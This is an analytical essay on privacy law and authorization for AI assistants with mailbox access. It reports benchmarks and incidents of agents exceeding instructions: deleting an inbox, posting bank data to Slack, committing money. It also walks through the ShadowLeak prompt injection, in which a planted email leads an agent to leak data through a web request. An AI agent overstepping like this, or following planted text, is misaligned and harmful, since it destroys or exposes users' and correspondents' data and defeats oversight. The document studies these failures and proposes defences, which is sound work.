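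Applied strictly to mail, this would make it unlawful for an assistant company to process Daniel's message at all, even to answer Maya's question about how he was. A filter could try to remove such messages before they reached the assistant, but it would have to process their contents to recognize them. The mailbox provider is better placed to run the filter because it already stores the messages, though it would still need its own legal ground for sorting them by health content.

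The assistant company might cite a 2019 judgment on search engines to argue that it has to act only once Daniel objects. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its responsibilities and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. But a search engine links to published pages, while Daniel wrote to one person. He is also unlikely to object to something he doesn't know about.

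Taken literally, the rules therefore forbid an assistant from reading messages for some tasks that most correspondents would probably accept. Legislators could permit these uses through a narrow exception for carrying out a recipient's request, with a ban on keeping the data afterwards.

### The duty to tell people

Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller to inform people when it gets their personal data from someone else. The notice must cover, among other things, who the controller is, why it is processing the data, what kinds of data it has and where they came from. The controller normally has at most a month to give this notice, but must do so sooner if it uses the data to contact the person or discloses them to someone else before then.

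A company that followed this rule for every correspondent might have to notify thousands of people about a single mailbox. The notices would be a nuisance, and they would tell Maya's correspondents that she uses an assistant. Article 14 makes an exception where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public.

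A public notice helps a little, but Daniel has no reason to visit the website of a company he has never used. In *Feedback on EDPB Guidelines 06/2020*, a response to the draft guidelines on bank data, an individual feared that companies would apply the exception so broadly as to make Article 14 "effectively meaningless", and the same concern applies to mail.

The exception is harder to justify when the assistant writes to someone. If it emails the dentist to query the bill, it could, with almost no effort, add a line at the bottom disclosing that an assistant helped with the message and linking to the company's notice. Daniel wouldn't see this line unless the assistant also wrote to him, but the people it deals with most directly would be informed.

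Daniel can also ask the company for a copy of his data and, because the company relies on legitimate interests, object to the processing. To answer him, the company would have to find his information among its users' chats and memories, where he might appear only as "Dan" or "my friend with the biopsy". In its summary of the ICO's report, Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that hidden flows between agents and tools make it harder to inform people and to let them use their rights. The AEPD says that an agent's memory must be designed from the start to support access, correction, deletion and objection. It also warns that activity logs can collect data about third parties who have nothing to do with the task.

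### Confidentiality in transit

EU law protects communications separately from personal data. Article 5 of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting, storing or monitoring communications without "the consent of the users concerned", unless a law authorizes it. Since December 2020, the rule has also covered web-based mail and messaging services.

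The plural "users" suggests that Daniel's agreement matters as well as Maya's, but the rule mainly protects messages on their way to the recipient. The directive's introductory text treats an email's transmission as complete once the recipient collects it, typically from the provider's server. An assistant that searches last month's mail for an invoice is therefore probably outside this rule, though the GDPR still applies. An assistant that processes each new message before Maya has seen it comes closer to intercepting it. Its maker could argue that the assistant collects the message for her, and courts would need to settle that question.

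American wiretap law also distinguishes between intercepting messages and reading stored ones. The federal Stored Communications Act lets a user authorize access to messages intended for her, so Maya can generally let an assistant search mail she has already received. The other person's consent becomes important when a program captures a message as it is being sent.

The federal Wiretap Act generally requires the consent of only one party, so Maya's agreement would be enough unless the interception was made to commit another crime or tort. Some states require consent from all parties. California's Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits unauthorized interception of communications in transit and, in a separate section, recording confidential communications without the consent of all parties.

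Recent cases about phone calls and meetings show how plaintiffs use these rules. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a complaint against SoundHound, whose voice agent allegedly answered a customer's call to a Chipotle restaurant and kept her information to improve its models. Another complaint concerns Granola, a notetaker that captures sound from the user's computer without appearing in the meeting. On some plans, it allegedly trains on anonymized meeting data by default. The customer can opt out, but participants without an account cannot. The plaintiff argues that Granola cannot rely on the customer's consent under the federal act because it allegedly violated California law.

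California courts disagree about when an AI service counts as a separate party to a conversation. Some treat it as an extension of the person using it, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others count it as a separate party if it is merely capable of doing so. A federal judge took the second approach in August 2025, in a case about a pizza-ordering assistant, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Under that test, a service might still count as a separate party even if the company promises not to train on messages, as long as its systems and terms would allow it.

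The closest case about mail is *Thele v. Google*. According to the National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), the complaint alleges that Google turned on Gemini features, which had been opt-in, for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around 10 October 2025. Unlike Maya's assistant, Gemini belongs to the company that runs the mailbox.

In July 2026, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury. The lawyer Vivian Wen explains that they alleged Gemini could have read sensitive messages but identified nothing it had read. They also couldn't seek an order to stop the practice, since they could switch the feature off themselves. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reported that the judge allowed them to amend the complaint, and Bleicher and Landis say they have since done so.

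The plaintiffs in *Thele* were Google users. A correspondent such as Daniel would have a better answer to the second point, because he can't switch off a feature in someone else's mailbox. But he would find the first point even harder to answer. Maya can look through her chats to see which messages her assistant used, while Daniel would have to learn this from her or from the company.

### Secretaries and spam filters

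People have long let others handle their mail without the sender's agreement. Secretaries open their managers' letters, some married couples share an inbox, and spam filters scan nearly every email. One view is that Daniel gave up control of his message when he sent it, and that Maya's assistant is one more helper handling her mail.

Google made a version of this argument in 2013, when it faced a suit over scanning Gmail messages for advertising. It compared this to a recipient's assistant opening a letter from a business colleague. Robertson reported in *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning* that Judge Lucy Koh allowed the suit to proceed. She did not accept that people had agreed to scanning for any purpose merely by writing to a Gmail user.

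The comparison with a secretary works well for the invoice. The dentist's office knows that patients pass bills to accountants, assistants and spouses, and probably wouldn't object to software that reads one to find a payment date. The comparison works less well for Daniel, because someone who writes to a friend's personal address about a biopsy usually doesn't expect other people to see the message, as they would if they were writing to a company director.

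A secretary also works for the recipient. A secretary who copied Daniel's letter to improve a service for other customers would be abusing the position, even if nobody recognized him in the result. A secretary sees only one employer's mail, whereas if Daniel wrote to ten friends about his biopsy and six used the same assistant, one company could hold six of his messages about it. The company might promise never to combine them, but Daniel didn't agree to give it that opportunity when he wrote to each friend.

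Spam filters are a better precedent for reading on this scale. In 2006, the EU's data-protection regulators accepted that mail providers could scan messages for viruses and spam as part of their duty to keep their services secure. The scanning protects senders as well as recipients, and is mainly used to decide where to put each message. An assistant may instead extract what Daniel wrote, repeat it in a chat and pass it to another tool.

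Spam filters already learn from people's mail, which makes a simple rule against training hard to defend. The best answer is that a filter learns to recognize unwanted messages, which is closely related to delivering mail safely, while a general language model learns to produce text for any purpose and may memorize some of what it reads. That difference justifies stricter treatment, but how strict depends on what the model does. A small model trained only to recognize invoices would be much closer to the filter.

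If the assistant stored Daniel's illness so that it could remind Maya to call him, a record of his health would sit on a company's servers, where a thief could copy it or a court could order the company to hand it over. The assistant could instead store only "Call Daniel on Thursday", which would remind Maya without recording his illness.

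## How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show how an agent can overstep without doing any obvious damage. Emily asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. The deleted messages were only promotions, so she has lost nothing she needed.

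Emily had asked for advice and kept the decision for herself, but an OAuth token would not have stopped the agent from acting. The scope gmail.modify allows a program to archive messages and move them to the trash, so Gmail would have accepted every request. The agent would also have passed a safety test for leaked data or lost money.

### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents do this. For each task they wrote an "authorization contract" with three parts:

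- The instruction is the user's request in ordinary language.
- The completion criteria describe what counts as finishing the task.
- The out-of-authorization actions are particular things the agent might do that the user did not ask for.

The agent receives the instruction but not the list of forbidden actions. After each run, a language model reads the record and judges separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it took any forbidden actions. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. One agent found the correct fix but exceeded its instructions by using the user's account to post a reply that contained sensitive code.

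An engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent also posted a public answer without approval, according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, which quotes The Verge. The advice was wrong, and sensitive data was briefly exposed after an employee acted on it.

The researchers collected 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research. They turned each into a task, then made 242 more by changing the setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent. Most of the pressures are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, an old instruction that still seems to apply, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. Other tasks contain malicious text, such as a planted command or a forged approval.

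The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated services and invented data. Like a broad token, the sandbox did not block the forbidden actions. The agents could always finish the task without taking them.

The study covered four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. Each combination ran in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. With 286 tasks, that made 6,864 runs.

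### What the agents did

Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. The framework also mattered, as GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

The agents finished 92% of the tasks. Configurations that finished more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their instructions. About 19% of the completed runs included a forbidden action. A user who judges an assistant by whether it finishes the job would miss these violations.

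| Comparison | Exceeded instructions | Exceeded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Effect of the forbidden action | Direct harm: 17.9% | No direct harm: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure | Malicious text: 17.6% | Ordinary pressure: 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

The overall figures for reasoning effort are nearly identical, but the models changed in opposite directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Zhang and colleagues do not establish why, but users cannot assume that higher reasoning effort will make an agent more careful about its limits.

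The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly hurt anyone. The small difference in the table could be due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly less likely to overstep when the action would directly hurt someone.

Another 87 pairs compared malicious text with ordinary pressure. Agents exceeded their instructions more often under ordinary pressure, and the difference was statistically significant. This may be partly because developers have worked hard to make models resist planted commands. A filter for malicious text would not help with a vague request from the user, because the request does not look like an attack. The result does not show that attacks are the smaller danger, because the benchmark used fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails and send it again.

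### Asking before acting

The difference between agents that consulted the user and those that didn't remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, effort setting and type of task. This doesn't establish that asking caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may have made the limit easier to notice, which would have led agents both to ask about it and to respect it. In that case, asking might have had little effect.

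The simulated user was also unusually dependable. It was another language model, instructed to refuse every action on the forbidden list. A real user might be asleep or approve the action out of fatigue.

Agents also asked many of their questions too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where agents both consulted the user and overstepped, every question came after the first forbidden action. An agent that deletes Maya's messages and then asks whether she is happy with the result gives her no chance to stop the deletion. Researchers could measure how much asking helps by giving agents the same tasks with and without the ability to contact the user.

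### How far the result applies

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That rate holds for tasks like theirs but is probably too high for everyday use. All 44 original cases came from known failures, every task includes some pressure, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text. Maya's invoice search would usually be much easier to handle properly.

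The benchmark could also miss some failures. It counts only the actions listed in each contract, so an agent that took another action it wasn't asked to take would still pass. Runs lasted at most about five minutes and 35 steps, too short to show what happens when an assistant uses standing access for months.

The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, is another possible source of error. A person who checked 100 runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with it about whether the task was completed in all 100, and about whether the agent stayed within its authorization in 97. In one disputed run, the user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person counted this as overstepping, but the model did not. Disagreements at this rate would not change the overall finding much, though they make differences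 of a point or two between configurations hard to trust.

The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once. Agents finished within their instructions in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of the sets. A user who sees an assistant behave well on a task once can't be sure it will do so again.

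### Using more power than the task needs

An agent can also do exactly what the user asked but use a more powerful tool than necessary. If Maya asks when her next appointment is, the agent can answer with a tool that reads only her calendar. A tool that searches her whole account would also work, but it may open her mail and documents.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models choose between ordinary tools and more powerful ones. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, the model had three of each, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, while the powerful tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

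Six of the models exceeded their instructions in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The companies that make these models have all since released newer ones, so the figures are better evidence of a common weakness than of how today's best assistants behave.

The errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one first in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. The errors were temporary, and every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt.

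Models may choose over-privileged tools partly because they don't consider how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 544 scenarios with eight models and added a label to each tool showing how powerful it was. These privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels showing response times did not have this effect. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed.

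Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least power necessary. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. A few extra words can therefore make a large difference, but they are too unreliable to replace limits that the model cannot override.

### Failures in real accounts

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her agents to ask for confirmation before acting. Goldman (2026) reports that they deleted her entire inbox instead. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that people can install on their own computers, and Yue had to run to the machine to stop them.

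Yue had tested the arrangement for weeks on a practice inbox. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, she later explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent lost its original instruction to ask first. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software often shortens or drops older material during a long task. The agent still had access to her mail after it lost the instruction.

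Another incident, in October 2026, involved Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor who used Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the agent posted a "monthly financial audit" to an executive channel on his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The message appeared under Mac's name and gave his bank balances and a detailed list of his expenses. When he confronted the agent, it apologized and offered to delete the post, but his colleagues had already read it.

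Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, although the cause remains uncertain. Whatever the cause, the agent had access to both the bank account and Slack. Reading the bank data was part of preparing a financial summary, and workplace agents normally post to Slack. The harm came from combining the two actions. Separate scopes for the bank account and Slack would not restrict where the bank data could go next or what a Slack message could contain.

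### How planted text turns access into a leak

Neither of those cases required an attacker. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text to try to cause a similar failure. The text has to make the agent collect private information and then send it out, by email or by other means, such as a request to a website.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated such an attack, which they called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. They sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to the agent. When the user asked the agent to research her recent mail, it read the planted message, found personal details in another email and added them to the address of a web page the researchers controlled. When the agent requested that page, the researchers received the details. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw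 before Radware published its findings.

The information left through the agent's web tool, so the attack did not depend on permission to send mail. A read-only connection to Gmail would have been just as vulnerable. Google's scopes limit what a program can do in a Google account, but not what the assistant can do with its other tools. To know how far her assistant could spread her mail, Maya would have to consider everything else it was connected to.

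The same thing can happen with other kinds of account. Parkinson and colleagues' paper on elastic least privilege mentions a reported attack on GitHub, a service that stores software code. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They note that a token limited to reading the one repository needed for the task would have prevented this. Such a token works well when the private material is stored elsewhere, but a mailbox holds both the attacker's message and the user's secrets, and the same scope usually covers both.

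### What it means to exceed authority

Zhang and colleagues take their idea of authorization from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the rules American courts have developed. It calls the person who delegates a task the principal. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. That authority includes steps necessary or incidental to the task.

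Suppose Maya asked a human secretary to find the dentist's invoice and gave him the key to her filing cabinet. He would be allowed to open a few letters to find it, but not to throw the others away, even though the key made that possible. But her past conduct might extend his authority. If she had told him every month to "sort out the bill" and never objected when he paid it, he could reasonably believe that she wanted him to pay this one too.

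On this view, an OAuth grant is like the key. Maya chose to give the assistant access, which is some evidence of what she wants, but her instruction is usually much better evidence of what she wants done on a particular day.

Emily's agent needed her approval for the deletions even though she lost only promotions. Under agency law, a principal who learns what an agent has done can approve it afterwards, and the act then counts as authorized. This is called ratification. Emily might be glad the promotions are gone, but she can ratify the deletions only if she finds out about them. If the messages had mattered, her disapproval would not necessarily bring them back.

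### Who answers for it

Agents that exceed their instructions pose a harder problem when they make promises to other people. The Star (2026) reports that a man named Heyneman asked his agent to arrange a speaking opportunity at an event. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and, against his instructions, agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about US$31,000) for a corporate sponsorship he could not afford.

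If a human assistant had done this, Heyneman might still have had to pay. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal is bound if his own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could make the deal. Heyneman could then have tried to recover the money from the assistant. If Heyneman was not bound, the businessman could usually have claimed against the assistant, because someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that he has the authority.

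Neither claim works against a program, which has no money and cannot be sued. The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and treats it as its user's instrument. On that approach, the bot's message was Heyneman's, much as if he had sent it from his phone. He could still argue that the businessman knew, or should have known, that the offer was a mistake.

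The approach fits programs that do only what they were set up to do. It seems harsher when a program departs from a clear instruction, as Heyneman's did. But the businessman had no part in choosing the bot and could not see its instructions, so making him bear the loss would be hard to justify if he had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Courts may not accept attempts to blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a business's own chatbot, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen to a consumer whose personal assistant made a promise.

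A user's approval can also weaken their position. In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that his agent had put four cartons in the cart and could not explain why. But according to the agent, Smith had checked out the cart himself. The shop could reasonably treat that as his order, whether or not he had read what was in it.

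Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026), quoting Axios, reports that major American banks have detected unauthorized outside agents in customers' accounts, some of them apparently attempting actions their users had not requested. American rules protect consumers against many unauthorized electronic transfers. However, a customer who gives another person the means of access generally bears the loss if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If the same rule applied to software, a customer who had shared her login with an agent could be responsible for transfers she had expressly forbidden.

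Whether users can recover losses from the assistant company depends on its terms, consumer law and the reason for the failure. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers the destruction of data that people do not use for work. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective assistant erased Maya's personal mail, she might be able to claim the cost of restoring it. The directive would not cover a sponsorship she never wanted, because it excludes purely financial losses.

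## Authorization limited to a single task

When an agent oversteps its instructions, its token usually allows the extra action. One remedy is to limit the token's permissions to what the instructions require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this ideal back to Saltzer and Schroeder and explains that organizations settled for assigning permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's access for every new task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program could read it and work out the permissions for each task.

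*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called PAuth, short for Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization. By submitting a task, a user would authorize only the steps needed to carry it out. She would see a consent screen only if the agent tried to do something the task did not imply.

### Operators and operations

A request to a service combines an operator (the kind of action) with operands (the details). "Transfer" is an operator, and "transfer $100 to Bob" is an operation. OAuth scopes cover operators but not operands, so if Maya tells an agent to send Bob $100, her bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. Once she agrees, the bank has no reason to refuse a transfer of $5,000 to a stranger.

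Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", don't work. First, each added detail multiplies the number of scopes, so a bank with separate scopes for 50 payees, 20 ranges of amounts and 12 months would need 12,000 of them. Second, amounts vary continuously, and any range wide enough to be practical includes amounts the user never mentioned. Third, some values don't exist yet when the user gives permission. A scope written in advance can't contain "a quarter of my balance", because the figure depends on what another bank reports later. Rich Authorization Requests can carry an exact payee and amount, but they also need each value beforehand, so a task with several steps would need the user's approval repeatedly.

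A spending cap is still useful, but it does not authorize every payment below it. If the user said to pay $100, a $500 cap does not entitle the agent to pay $499.

### Paying a quarter of a balance

In the paper's main example, a user has a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account. She tells her agent to check the card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from the Chase account.

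She signs the text of the task digitally, so the agent cannot alter it, and the agent passes it to both banks. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program, using a list of the tools that the two banks offer. Nobody runs this program. Ordinary software extracts from it only the part that determines the bank's own action, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

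```
balance = the card balance that Citi reports
require:  balance > 1000
allow:    transfer (balance / 4) from her Chase account to her Citi card
```

The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi's slice allows that request, so Citi returns the figure, $1,200, in what the paper calls an envelope. An envelope holds a value and a record of how it arose, and the server that produced the value signs the envelope. The agent then asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is more than $1,000, and checks that $300 is a quarter of the balance. All the checks pass, so Chase makes the transfer without asking the user.

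If planted text leads the agent to request $301, or to send the $300 to someone called John, the request doesn't match the slice, so Chase asks the user whether she wants that exact transfer. The agent cannot avoid this check by inventing a larger balance, because it cannot forge Citi's signature.

Only the translation step uses a language model. That model receives the signed task and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so an attacker's text in a mailbox cannot reach it. If it fails to produce a valid program after two retries, the server refers every request to the user for approval.

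The check matches the details of each request but, as the paper describes it, does not count requests. An agent that sent the correct $300 payment twice might therefore pass both times unless the bank had its own protection against duplicates. Sharma and colleagues do say that servers must prevent an agent from replaying an approved request in another session.

### What the check would do for Maya

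If Google supported PAuth, its model might translate Maya's request about the invoice roughly as follows. The tool names are invented.

```
results = search_mail("dentist invoice")
invoice = read_message(first of results)
create_event("Dentist payment", date = LLM(invoice), guests = none)
```

Gmail would let the agent run this search and open the first result, but not fetch a password-reset message or send mail without asking her. Google Calendar would let it create only an event without guests. This would prevent it from leaking data through calendar invitations, which is possible even with the narrowest available scopes.

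The date is harder because finding it in a dentist's letter takes a language model, and a server cannot predict what another model will extract. PAuth represents such a value with a placeholder that no real value can match, so Google Calendar would always ask Maya to approve the event. Alternatively, the agent could read the invoice first and then submit a second task with the payment date written in and highlighted for her to confirm. Either way, she has to answer a question. Seeing the date helps, but she can't tell whether it is right without looking at the invoice. If a forged invoice came first in the search results, the wrong date would look just as plausible.

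PAuth suits payments better than searches. A person looking for an invoice tries some words, opens a message, finds it's the wrong one and tries again. PAuth compares exact values, so it would interrupt Maya if the agent searched for "dental bill" instead of "dentist invoice", or if the first result was her sister's message and the agent tried to open the second. The mailbox would be much safer than under gmail.readonly, but the agent could do little exploring by itself.

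### One hundred tasks and 634 attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built from an existing set of simulated tasks for studying agent security. AuthBench contains 100 ordinary tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping, and 634 adversarial calls, which are requests that depart from those tasks by changing an amount or a recipient, using a tool the task doesn't need, or skipping a condition such as a budget.

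PAuth let all 100 tasks run without prompting the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Approving each call by hand would have taken considerable effort, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. The results were the same on two agent platforms.

The score of 100 applies to tasks that the researchers had reworded where necessary. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interruption and 29 led to a question. One original task was to update next month's rent payment, and the new version added the amount. Another was to add a new colleague, whose details were in someone else's message, to the "necessary" channels on Slack. The new version supplied her name, email address and the two channels. These are small changes, but people often delegate a task because they don't want to look such things up.

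In the paper, a "blocked" call is one that makes PAuth ask the user a question. PAuth never refuses a request outright. The evaluation involved no human participants, so it didn't measure how people would answer. Even with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved some unsafe requests. PAuth's questions would be rarer and would name the exact action that didn't match, which ought to help. But stopping any of the 634 blocked calls would still depend on a user noticing the problem, and some users would miss some of them.

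### What the guarantee depends on

PAuth's guarantee assumes that the task is clear, that the user reviews it carefully, that the interface shows her the text she is signing, and that each server translates it correctly. The paper states these assumptions, along with more ordinary ones such as secure connections.

GPT-4.1 did most of the translation on AuthBench, three other models handled some of the tasks, and none made an error. Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks made accurate translation easier, since most were unambiguous and every necessary tool was available.

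Related tests suggest that matching permissions to a task gets harder as the task needs more tools. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) keeps OAuth but has the authorization server compare the access an agent requests with the user's task. On the paper's own test set, GPT-4o judged requests correctly 96% of the time when a task needed one tool, but only 72% of the time when it needed three. In the harder cases, it approved just 57% of the tools the task required. *CAPMAS* (2026) trained a small model to select up to ten tools from 3,176, and the selection included everything a task needed about 91% of the time. These figures don't predict PAuth's error rate, because these systems match tasks with permissions while PAuth's models write programs, and because GPT-4o is now old. They do suggest that 100 clean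 translations are too few to establish how reliable PAuth's translation is. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests task-limited tokens with permissions that people wrote for each task, so it shows whether a server can enforce the limits but not whether a model can infer them.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would usually be harmless. The server refuses anything its rules don't cover, so a wrong rule mostly leads to an unnecessary question. It would let a bad payment through only if it happened to match the payment's recipient and amount.

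That reasoning is sound for random errors but weaker for ambiguous instructions, which the agent's model and the server's model may misread in the same way. Suppose Maya has two invoices from the dentist, one already paid, and asks her agent to pay "the dentist's invoice". If both models take this to mean the most recent one, the request matches the slice and the bank pays, even if she meant the other. PAuth checks whether the two readings agree, which doesn't prove that either is what she meant. The researchers treat ambiguity as a separate problem, and they are right that OAuth grants too much even when a task is clear. They suggest that the agent restate the task and ask the user to confirm it.

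Maya can review a sentence she has just written more easily than she can judge a consent screen. Reviewing it becomes harder when the agent rewrites the sentence to fill in missing values, because she is then effectively reading an approval prompt. If she pastes part of an email into her request, any line planted in that text would become part of the task she signs, and every server would treat it as her instruction.

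The interface matters because an agent that could change the text before Maya signed it, or sign for her, would defeat the scheme. This is a practical worry with agents that operate a browser, because text planted on a web page can lead them to authorize access that wasn't specified in the task, according to *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026).

### What each server learns

Under OAuth, a bank receives the transfer an agent requests but not the instruction behind it, whereas PAuth gives every server involved the full text of the task. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a server can't check an agent against a task it hasn't received, and hiding the task would mean trusting the agent to report on itself.

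In one of the paper's shopping tasks, the user asks for the cheapest item under $80 and says she doesn't want to spend more. The bank needs to know this limit to check the payment, but the shop receives the same text and so learns the most she is willing to pay. In one of the two test setups, the software also sent every task to all five connected services, including those the task didn't involve.

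Personal tasks would reveal more. If Maya asked her agent to pay the dentist and then write to Daniel about his biopsy, her bank would receive the sentence about Daniel. She could avoid this by submitting two tasks. But the researchers encourage agents to combine more steps into each task to reduce the number of approvals, which is more convenient but less private.

PAuth places tighter limits on sharing the values that servers produce. A server receives data from another server only if its slice needs them. Chase, for example, needs the Citi balance to calculate a quarter of it. The researchers say that the user implicitly consents to this disclosure by linking the accounts in her task. That is a fair reading of an instruction to pay a quarter of a balance, but it would not extend to Daniel's diagnosis, since Maya can't consent for him.

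### Jobs without definite steps

The instruction "Keep my inbox tidy" doesn't specify which messages to act on, how many actions to take or when to stop. To translate it, a server would have to decide what counts as clutter. That judgment requires a language model, so each decision would become a placeholder that leads to a question. PAuth's restricted programs also contain no open-ended loops, so the server's model must write out repeated steps one by one, which it can't do for mail that hasn't arrived.

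Maya could make the job more specific by asking the agent to archive every newsletter older than 30 days from five named senders. The programs can filter a list by age and sender, so this would work if Gmail offered a single tool for archiving a whole list. But she would have done most of the thinking herself, and the permission would end with the task, so she would have to grant a new one for next month's newsletters.

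Even a task with an obvious end can leave the agent's limits unspecified. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see the traveller's identity documents. An agent may also discover what it needs only as it works, so Parkinson and colleagues argue that useful agents need authority that can change. Standing rules suit these tasks better, and systems such as Progent and Amazon's AgentCore enforce rules that people write in advance.

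### MiniScope and the smallest set of scopes

PAuth would require each account provider to add software to its servers and pay for a translation of every task, at an average cost of between $0.002 and $0.038 in the tests. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the OAuth tokens and do the checking for services that don't take part, but security would then depend on that intermediary.

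*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) already works in roughly that position, between the agent and the user's accounts, but with far coarser limits. It holds the real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. The agent submits a plan listing the tools it wants to use, and MiniScope finds the scopes that would cover the plan while allowing as few other operations as possible. It then asks the user to allow those scopes once, for the session, or always. It checks every later request and forwards only those the allowed scopes cover.

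MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes using the providers' documentation, which lists the scopes that permit each operation. It ranks one scope above another if the first permits everything the second does and more. Several scopes often permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar, so choosing among them is an optimization problem. An ordinary solver handles the problem quickly, and MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time.

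When the researchers applied the method to real products in 2025, they found six connectors that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which offered only reading at the time, had permission for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. ChatGPT's calendar connector had permission for 12 and needed five.

For Maya's invoice, MiniScope would request read-only access to Gmail and one scope for creating the event. If the agent followed a planted instruction to forward her password-reset message, its new plan would need permission to send email, and Maya would see a request unrelated to the invoice. She would have to notice this herself, because MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for whatever plan the agent submits, even if the agent has been misled.

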